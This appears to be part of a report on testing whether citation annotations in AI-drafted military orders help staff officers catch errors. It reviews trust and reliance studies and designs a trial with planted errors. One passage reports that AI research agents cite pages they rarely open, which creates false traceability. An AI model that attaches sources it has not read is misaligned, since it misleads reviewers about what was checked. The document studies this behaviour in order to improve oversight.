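Other experiments also suggest that passages and explanations affect people differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from an invented assistant that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links. When the assistant was right and gave no links, an explanation raised agreement with it from 67.2% to 78.2%. Explanations also raised agreement when the assistant was wrong, while links reduced it. The test was favourable to links, because all of them led to real and relevant pages.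 In a smaller study in the same paper, people who consulted ChatGPT's sources still agreed with a wrong answer in four of 30 cases.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found the same weakness with much older models. Explanations helped people check claims faster than retrieved passages did, but when an explanation was wrong, people did worse than with no help.

Reviewers given an explanation don't have to judge the claim themselves, as they would with only the source passage. The same problem can arise with the automatic checks described earlier, in which a second model decides whether a source supports a claim. If the tool prints "supported" beside the bridge rating, the officer is in the same position as the group that caught 40% of the errors. The tool can instead use the second model's verdict to decide which claims the officer sees first, and then show the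 officer only the passage.

### Citations as badges

The experiments on passages mostly describe people who looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues discarded a participant's answers on any article if that person had hardly opened the supporting material. The results may therefore not apply to readers who see a link but never open it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether the presence of a link alone affects readers' trust. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant search results, and others were random links from other participants' questions.

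Ding and colleagues report that answers with citations earned more trust, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Random links also raised trust, though less than relevant ones, but the gain disappeared when participants checked them. Those answers averaged 7.55 for trust, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking generally went with lower trust, but the experiment doesn't establish which came first. Seeing a poor link may lower trust, and people who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check.

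A larger experiment found a much weaker badge effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some screenshots had source icons, some had confidence labels, and some had neither. Participants couldn't open links in a screenshot, so any effect had to come from the links' appearance. The labels made small differences to first impressions, and often none compared with no label. Any effect vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right.

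Participants in that experiment judged the answers' accuracy poorly, whatever the label. They rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. The incorrect drug answer recommended a starting dose five times too high.

The number of citations is also a poor guide to quality. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots and found no reliable relation between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of answers, and was right 93.7% of the time, while GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% of answers and was right 85.0% of the time. An executive officer who compared two draft orders by how many links they contain could easily prefer the worse one.

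### Confidence labels and highlighted doubt

The confidence labels in the screenshot experiment showed either high confidence, such as 85%, or low confidence, such as 30%. The difference moved people's accuracy rating only from 3.62 to 3.77, far less than it should have if they had taken the figures at face value.

Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight chatbot users suggest a reason. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings in the same conversation. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". An officer who read "90%" beside the bridge rating that way would skip checking the claim, although the label was never meant to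 show that it had been checked. A staff tool should print what the figure means, for example "90% likely to be true, from one report, not checked by a person".

Wrong labels also do harm. When participants were told whether answers were right, a wrong answer reduced their trust more if it had been labeled high-confidence. An agent that labels a false march time 95% confident may therefore lead officers to ignore all its labels, including the useful ones.

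Highlighting doubtful words is more specific than labelling a whole answer, but studies of it have had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlights made people less likely to accept wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which uncertainty highlights reduced reliance on wrong answers but often slowed people down, and did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another study, programmers finished faster when software highlighted the code they were likely to need to change.

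Highlights therefore seem to help when they mark the places that need work, but the claims a language model gives low confidence may not be those places. In the invented set of 50 claims used earlier, most of the errors were outside the lowest-confidence group, so highlighting that group would have drawn the officer's attention away from them.

General warnings have even less effect. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. The brigade from the 101st Airborne could write such a description from the errors it found in its own drafts, such as wrong unit designations and march times. The operations officer would then know which records to open.

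### How often anyone opens the links

Web browsing provides the largest record of link use outside the laboratory. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. Google placed an AI-written summary with cited sources above the results of about 18% of searches. On those pages, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% for ordinary results on pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with a summary.

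The 1% figure slightly understates how often people check sources. It covers only the first three sources in each summary and only the person's next action, so it misses anyone who came back to a source later. Most searches also have little at stake. Still, people almost never used the links in front of them.

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked a citation in 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. A check meant only moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one.

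AI-written clinical notes with linked evidence would be a closer parallel to a staff's work, because a doctor has to read and sign the draft and answers for it. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of how people check AI advice in real settings, and recommended recording behaviour such as which sources users consult. A headquarters could do this from the first day, since its software can log every link an officer opens.

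Reviewers who open few links leave many errors in place. Suppose ten of an order's 200 claims have links that do not support them. An officer who opens 20 links at random will find one of the ten on average, but has a 34% chance of finding none, in which case the officer could truthfully report that every link opened was sound.

AI agents often do not open the links either. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) measured how often agents that write cited reports open the pages they cite. Across several sets of questions, OpenAI's Luna opened 9 to 19% of them and Sol 16 to 30%, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5 opened 1.1 to 3.5% and Opus 5.5 opened 0.2 to 2.3%. The agents mostly cited pages after seeing only the extracts that a search engine returned. An agent working this way might see the rating of Bridge 4 but miss the one-vehicle limit in the next sentence.

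False traceability can therefore begin before the draft reaches an officer. If the agent and the reviewer each independently opened one link in ten, 81% of the links in the order would go unopened.

### Whether careful readers agree

Reviewers who do read the evidence can still reach different verdicts. Intelligence agencies have long faced a form of this problem in grading reports against the standards in Directive 203. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues tested this grading in *Better Together* (2019). Fifteen trained raters used a rubric based on the directive to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters' scores were unreliable, but the reliability of group averages was good to excellent. The researchers advised using at least three raters for each report.

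A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If r is the reliability of one rater, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With an illustrative r of 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of five has a reliability of 2 / 2.6 = 0.77. The formula assumes that the raters work independently, but three officers who discuss a claim before scoring it may adopt the senior officer's view.

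The raters in that study judged the quality of whole reports, which is harder than deciding whether a paragraph gives a bridge a 70-tonne rating. But people also disagree on narrower questions, as the blind relabelling of numbers in AI-written research papers showed.

A battalion cannot spare three readers for every claim. It could have one reader check the looked-up facts and ask three officers to judge the enemy reserve's speed and the overall conclusion about the crossing. Each officer would write down a verdict before seeing the others'.

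### When a signature stands in for a check

The signature on an order gives it authority. On an annotated order, readers may also take it as proof that somebody followed the links.

Suppose the operations officer receives the crossing plan with all sixteen records filled in, assumes that the section that supplied the figures has checked them, and passes the plan on. The executive officer sees the complete records and assumes that the operations officer opened the important ones. The commander then signs the order, though none of the three has read the engineers' second sentence. The commander of A Company, who might have questioned a bare "0400" in an unannotated draft, sees a sourced time in a signed order and plans around it.

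Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who filed AI-written documents citing invented authorities, and treated the inventions as failures of professional verification rather than as excusable errors by a tool. This rule makes clear who is to blame, but it takes effect only after the filing, and the lawyers who broke it had signed documents they had not checked. Holding a commander responsible for the crossing time would likewise settle who answers for a delay only after the battalion was late.

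A better arrangement would record checking separately from the commander's approval of the order. Each record would have a "Checked by" field with the officer's name, the time, the document the officer opened, and the officer's verdict. The field would read "not checked" until somebody filled it in. A commander could then sign an order with 150 of its 200 claims unchecked, and both the commander and the companies would know which ones they were.

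This field can itself become a badge, because officers who have to fill in 200 of them before a deadline may do so without checking. The software's log of opened links is harder to fake, but it doesn't show whether the officer read the passage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues likewise note that the extra clicks in their study could mean closer checking or confusion about where to click.

Reviewers give more convincing evidence of a check when they supply something that only a reader of the source could know. For the bridge, the tool could hide the draft's figure and ask an engineer to enter the rating and any conditions from the report. The engineer types "70 tonnes, one vehicle at a time", and the software shows this next to the draft's claim and the 45-second interval. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that related methods, which make people stop and think before they see or accept an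 AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance but often lowered usability and user satisfaction. Few officers would put up with this for 200 claims, but at three minutes each, a staff could do it for the ten most important in half an hour.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

None of these experiments used a military staff. Most of the participants were members of the public who were paid a few dollars for a short task and faced no consequences if they were wrong. Officers know their subject, can ask the author of a report what it means, and may bear the consequences of a mistake themselves. The section chiefs in the 101st Airborne brigade did catch errors in their AI-written drafts, which suggests that trained people look for mistakes when they expect them.

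Other conditions in a headquarters are worse than in the laboratory. Officers are tired, the deadline is fixed, and a lieutenant may hesitate to reopen a claim that a major has approved. Some officers, like the Marine students, will review material outside their field. The NASA study probably comes closest to these conditions. Its participants were experts reading unfamiliar papers under time pressure, and annotation made them doubt the model but did not visibly change what they did.

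Any time saving is unlikely to be the same size in staff work, because a page of science news is easier to read than a movement table. The advantage of passages over explanations is more likely to hold, because it appeared in experiments with different people, questions and models and has a plausible cause. Annotation should therefore increase checking when each link opens on the exact passage with its conditions in view, the tool leaves the judgement to the officer, the officer knows which kinds of claim tend to be wrong, and the schedule allows time to check. If the links are there only for appearance, a staff should expect false traceability, and more of it as the annotations become more complete.

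Better drafting makes this harder. In the experiments the AI was wrong 30 to 50% of the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If an agent gets one claim in a hundred wrong and each error wastes an hour, a one-minute check of every claim takes more time than it saves, because it breaks even at one error in 60. A busy officer would then be right to stop opening the links. But a 200-claim order would still contain two errors on average. If one of them is the bridge's load limit, the unit could lose a tank and its crew, so that link is worth opening even if the agent is almost never wrong.

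## Measuring whether annotation saves review time

Annotation makes each check quicker, but an officer first has to read the annotations, and a wrong claim is easier to believe when a source is cited beside it. A headquarters can estimate the combined effect before paying for a trial. The inputs in the model below are all invented, and a trial would replace them with measured figures.

### A cost model for one hour of review

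Suppose a draft order has 120 claims, 6 of them wrong, and a reviewer has 60 minutes to check claims picked at random. Without annotation, each check takes 4 minutes, and the reviewer recognises 90% of the wrong claims examined. With annotation, the reviewer spends 12 of the 60 minutes reading the format, and each check then takes 1.5 minutes. But the annotation makes wrong claims look well sourced, so the reviewer recognises only 60% of those examined.

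| Step | No annotation | Annotation, full hour | Annotation, 8 links opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes left for checking | 60 | 60 − 12 = 48 | 48 |
| Claims checked | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 | 48 ÷ 1.5 = 32 | 8 |
| Wrong claims among them | 15 × 6/120 = 0.75 | 32 × 6/120 = 1.6 | 8 × 6/120 = 0.4 |
| Errors found | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.68 | 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |

A reviewer who uses the full hour finds more errors with annotation than without, though about five of the six errors stay in the order either way. A reviewer who opens only eight links finds about a third as many errors as a reviewer with no annotations.

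To match the 0.675 errors found without annotation (0.68 when rounded), a reviewer using annotations has to check n claims, where n × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.675. That gives 22.5, or about 23 checks, which take 46.5 minutes including the reading. Stopping there saves 13.5 minutes without finding fewer errors.

With the other inputs unchanged, annotation still breaks even if reading the format takes 26 minutes, if a check takes 2.1 minutes, or if the share of errors recognised falls to 42%. The number of wrong claims in the draft does not affect the comparison, because it changes both results in the same proportion.

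The number of claims the reviewer checks matters most, because it is the input most likely to fall below the level needed to break even. Break-even requires the reviewer to open about one link in five. In the chatbot experiment described in the previous section, participants checked a citation in about one cited answer in ten. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that 12 interviewed peer reviewers of scientific papers also chose which citations to verify, and generally considered citations less critical than other parts of a paper.

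Measuring only review time would hide the extra errors that a faster reviewer misses. The reviewer who opens eight links finishes in 24 minutes, which saves 36 minutes (60%). *Counting the Bandages* proposes dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors missed, which gives the time lost per error at which the saving disappears. Here the result is 36 ÷ 0.435, or about 83 minutes. If each extra missed error takes more than 83 minutes of the battalion's time, the faster review loses time overall.

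The model assumes that reviewers pick what to check at random, so it probably underestimates how well both kinds of review work, because a good reviewer chooses where to look. In the same paper's test, an AI reviewer allowed to look up one figure in a financial brief picked the incorrect figure 32% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. Annotation could improve an officer's choice by showing which claims rest on a single old report, or worsen it by making every claim look equally well supported.

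### How the inputs compare with a real trial

The model assumes that annotation cuts the time for a check by more than 60%. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller saving. In the study, 66 law students reviewed debt collection cases in which a court had ruled without hearing from the debtor, and decided whether each case met seven legal requirements. One group had only the case files. The other also had an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to their source pages, and was 25.9% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate.

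If annotation cut a four-minute check by 25.9%, to just under three minutes, and took no extra time to read, the reviewer in the model would check about 20 claims in the hour. At a 60% recognition rate, the reviewer would find 0.6 errors, slightly fewer than with no annotation. At 90%, the reviewer would find 0.9. So whether a saving of this size helps depends on reviewers still recognising errors as well as before.

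The students did, and on four of the five requirements that at least one case failed, the group with AI caught at least as large a share of the failures. But the AI in that trial examined documents that other people had written, and it could recommend rejecting them. An agent that annotates its own order attaches evidence in favour of its own claims, so the result may not carry over. The unaided group had no AI, so we cannot tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the quotations and how much from the recommendations.

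The time saved varied with the kind of check. Students saved 30 to 34% of their time on four requirements that made them search many pages for a fact. They saved 7% on one they could check at a known place in the file and 18% on one that took extended reasoning, but neither of those savings was statistically significant. Links therefore seem to save the most time when an officer only has to find a fact.

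### The same drafts, with and without annotations

To isolate the effect of annotation, a staff trial should give two groups identical AI-written drafts and show the annotations to only one group. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this. The researchers labelled some passages of human-written code as the work of a language model. They rotated the labels and the order of the files among 32 software practitioners, so that each passage appeared with the label to some reviewers and without it to others. Reviewers looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer but scanned it no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

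A staff can have each officer review some drafts with annotations and others without, and never the same draft twice. This cancels out differences between officers, but officers may carry habits from one kind of draft to the other. An officer who learns from a link that bridge ratings come with conditions will look for conditions in the next draft too. Rotating the order balances this effect but doesn't remove it. Giving each officer only one kind of draft avoids it but requires more officers.

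A third group can show whether the format has any potential. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Some developers worked alone, some started from a ChatGPT review, and others started from a review that the researchers had written to identify every planted problem but presented as an AI's work.

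| Starting point | Average time | Planted problems found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 42 minutes | 50% |
| ChatGPT's review | 56 minutes | 50% |
| Complete review, presented as AI | 57 minutes | 100% |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, and Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small. ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2024, so the second row is out of date. The third row, the perfect review, does not depend on the model. Even that review did not visibly save time, because reviewers still had to read each comment and confirm it in the code. The equivalent in a staff trial is a group that reviews drafts whose links a person has corrected, so that every wrong claim plainly contradicts its source. If that group is no faster and finds no more errors, a better drafting agent will not make the format useful.

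Officers also need practice before timing begins. Worledge and colleagues gave their students 80 minutes of training, including trial cases. Practice can build trust as well as skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An officer who has used a drafting tool for months will have seen many sound drafts, so a trial that opens with one or two error-free drafts is closer to real conditions.

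### Choosing the errors to plant

Trials need planted errors because real ones are unevenly spread and often scarce. In each group, the law students' 204 reviews included 32 failures of one requirement, 6 of another and none of two others. With only six failures, one student's decision changes the detection rate by 17 percentage points.

The mix of planted errors should resemble the mistakes that agents make, so many should be wrong claims with plausible links, like the misattributed numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers. The river crossing supplies examples of several kinds of error.

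| Kind of error | Planted version | What the officer must do to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure contradicts its source | The draft gives Bridge 4 an 80-tonne rating, and the linked report says 70 | Open the link |
| Right figure, wrong subject | The tank weighs 60 tonnes, and the linked entry is for a tank without its mine plough | Read the label on the entry |
| Missing condition | The last vehicle crosses at 0400, and the linked report allows one vehicle at a time | Read the next sentence |
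| Outdated source | The link opens Tuesday's report, and Wednesday's cuts the rating | Search for newer reports |
| Omission | The draft leaves out the enemy company 15 kilometres away | Compare the draft with the intelligence summary |

Annotation should help most with errors of the first kind and least with omissions, which have no record to open. A trial without omissions would therefore overstate the format's benefit. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Annotations may also draw officers' attention away from what the draft lacks. The developers who began with ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the lines it had already raised.

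Errors should also vary in how obvious they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test in which 177 errors were planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers, at several levels of severity. Almost every AI reviewer had a higher average detection rate for blatant errors than for subtle ones. If a trial used only blatant errors, every officer could therefore catch nearly all of them, with or without annotations.

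The trial staff should run the drafts through the headquarters' usual software checks before the officers see them. Otherwise officers could get credit for finding errors, such as misspelled unit codes, that the software would catch in practice. Someone other than the vendor should plant the errors, and the vendor should not see the list.

Some planted errors contain clues that make them easier to catch. The wrong figures in the financial briefs of *Counting the Bandages* included stale figures, transposed digits and figures copied from another company. Copying left the same number in the brief twice, and the AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, compared with 44 to 67% of the other kinds. The paper also cites a study showing that tests with planted errors can overstate how well reviewers detect real ones.

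### What to record

Review time should run from when an officer opens a draft to when the officer returns a corrected version. *FactReview* (2026), which compares AI-assisted and independent reviews of research papers, includes the time spent reading the AI's report and checking its evidence. Leaving that time out would remove the 12 minutes in the cost model. The trial also needs a room free of interruptions. Tufano and colleagues discarded 13 of their 72 timings because they were plainly wrong.

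An error should count as found only if the officer identifies the claim and either corrects it or explains what is wrong, because noticing an error does not fix the order. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the American food assistance programme, varies detection and correction separately. The number of jurisdictions that met their target under AI-only review fell to 17 when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged instead of 80%, and it fell to the same number when the AI detected fewer errors. Failed corrections in the simulation still take review time, as they would in a headquarters.

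A study should separately count false alarms, meaning correct claims that an officer marks as wrong. An officer who doubts everything will catch every planted error but return a useless order. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the 71 catches do not show how much time a reader would waste on the best system's other comments. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a fuller test of an AI checker. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see how many it caught, and also had people judge whether the problems it reported in 60 published papers were real.

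Officers should also state, from 0 to 100%, how sure they are of each verdict. If annotation makes officers surer of their verdicts on the planted errors they miss, that is direct evidence of false traceability. In the law students' trial, average confidence rose by 2.2 points out of 100 with AI, which could be chance. Claims that an officer never reached should be recorded as unchecked. The law students' trial automatically recorded unfinished requirements as satisfied, which in a staff trial would mix claims that an officer had approved with claims that nobody had read.

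Finally, somebody who does not know which group an officer was in should score the corrected drafts, with all annotations stripped out.

### How many officers

Suppose officers find 30% of the planted errors without annotation, and the headquarters wants to know if annotation raises that to 50%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. These correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the errors needed in each group:

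n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.3)² = 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04 ≈ 90

The formula treats every planted error as a separate test. But a careful officer will find many and a hurried one few, so ten errors in front of one officer carry less information than ten in front of ten officers. With ten errors each and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same officer, the number needed grows by a factor of

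1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That makes 171 errors, which requires 18 officers in each group, or 36 in all. Each group needs 26 officers if the correlation is 0.2. If every officer works in both conditions, 18 officers could supply as many results as 36, but each would have to review twice as many drafts.

The gap between 30% and 50% is far wider than the cost model predicts. In the model, the reviewer finds 11% of the errors without annotation and 16% with it, and detecting that difference would take about 155 officers per group. A shorter draft would reduce the number of officers needed. With 40 claims and four minutes of reading, the reviewer in the model finds 34% of the errors without annotation and 56% with it, a difference that a study could detect with 18 officers per group.

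Two wrong claims in 40 would keep the error rate at 5%, and each officer would need to review five one-hour drafts to see ten errors. With five errors in each draft, two hours would be enough. But frequent errors would put officers on their guard, and research on visual search has found that people often miss rare items, so the shorter trial could overstate how many errors officers would catch at 5%. The longer trial is the better test, though it takes 180 officer-hours, which a staff college could spare but few battalions could.

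The analysis also has to allow for the small number of officers. In a simulation for *Counting the Bandages* with 16 workers, a common way of calculating 95% intervals captured the true value only 88% of the time, because it treated each worker's tasks as independent. A method that recalculates the result with one worker left out at a time captured it 95% of the time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of 20 trainee radiologists, also groups the answers by person and corrects for the small sample.

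Review time is harder to measure than error detection because it varies so much between people and between drafts. *Counting the Bandages* reanalyses a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which 16 software developers completed 246 tasks with and without AI. That trial could reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% change would have taken about 1,350 tasks. A staff trial of this size may therefore show whether annotation helps officers find errors but be too small to detect a modest time saving.

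### Measures that mislead

Drafting speed is easy to measure and usually impressive, but it leaves out review time. *Counting the Bandages* shows this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. An expert took 404 minutes on average, GPT-5 drafted in about 4.5, and reviewing a draft took 109. If an expert reviews every draft, the whole process can be at most 3.6 times faster, however good the drafts are. The 36% figure attached to Thunderforge has the same gap, since its publicity gives no review time. In medicine, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that a study drawing on 146,000 conversations with patients concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

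The share of claims with a citation measures whether the agent followed its formatting instructions. In the invented draft, all 120 claims could have a link, including the six wrong ones, and the share would be 100% whether the reviewer found all six errors or none. A buyer who sets a target for this figure gives the vendor a reason to attach a source to claims that have none. A better measure is the share of links that support their claims in a sample officers have checked by hand.

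A buyer can use satisfaction ratings to judge whether officers will put up with the tool, but the ratings don't measure time saved. Lin and colleagues asked people who tried BLIP how useful each passage was in supporting the model's answer. The ratings were high, but a convincing passage for a wrong answer might score well too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but the measured time savings were inconsistent. People also misjudge their own speed. The developers METR studied were off by about 40 percentage points when they estimated how much AI had sped them up.

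Lower trust in the AI can mislead in the other direction, because it looks like healthy scepticism. In the PaperTrail study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, trust fell but the amount people edited did not visibly change.

### Adopting, changing or dropping the format

Before the trial begins, the headquarters should write down what it will do with each possible result, because afterwards almost any result can seem to favour a tool that people have already paid for.

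| Result with annotations | Decision |
|---|---|
| Officers find more errors, including those with plausible links, in no more time and with no more false alarms | Adopt |
| Officers find more contradicted figures but miss more errors with plausible links | Change the links to show the whole passage, its date and its conditions, and test again |
| Officers open few links and find no more errors than before | Change the task: require checks on the ten most important claims and drop the rest of the records from view |
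| Officers finish sooner but miss more errors | Adopt only if the break-even price exceeds what a missed error costs |
| Officers are no faster and find no more errors, even with corrected links | Drop |

The link log helps separate the second row from the third. If officers opened the links to the planted errors and still missed them, the problem is in the passages. If they never opened the links, the cause may be the schedule or trust in the draft. *Counting the Bandages* made this distinction with AI reviewers. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none, and in every such case the reviewer had not looked up a figure that would have exposed the error. Telling the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. Officers may respond differently, but a staff could run the same comparison by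 telling half of them that the tool has a strong record.

With 18 officers per group, the margin of error on the difference in detection is about 14 percentage points either way. If detection is 5 points higher with annotated drafts, the true effect could be anything from 9 points worse to 19 points better. Such an inconclusive result would justify a larger trial, or a limited adoption in which the headquarters keeps counting errors, but not a vendor's claim that the format is at least as safe as the old one.

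Headquarters should keep checking after they adopt the format, partly because a later version of the agent may be accurate enough to make some checks unnecessary. In the previous section's example, a one-minute check is no longer worthwhile when fewer than one claim in 60 is wrong. To be 95% confident that an agent is that accurate, a staff would have to check about 180 claims of the same kind in a row and find no errors. If it found one error, the agent might still be that accurate, but the staff would have to check many more claims before it could stop.
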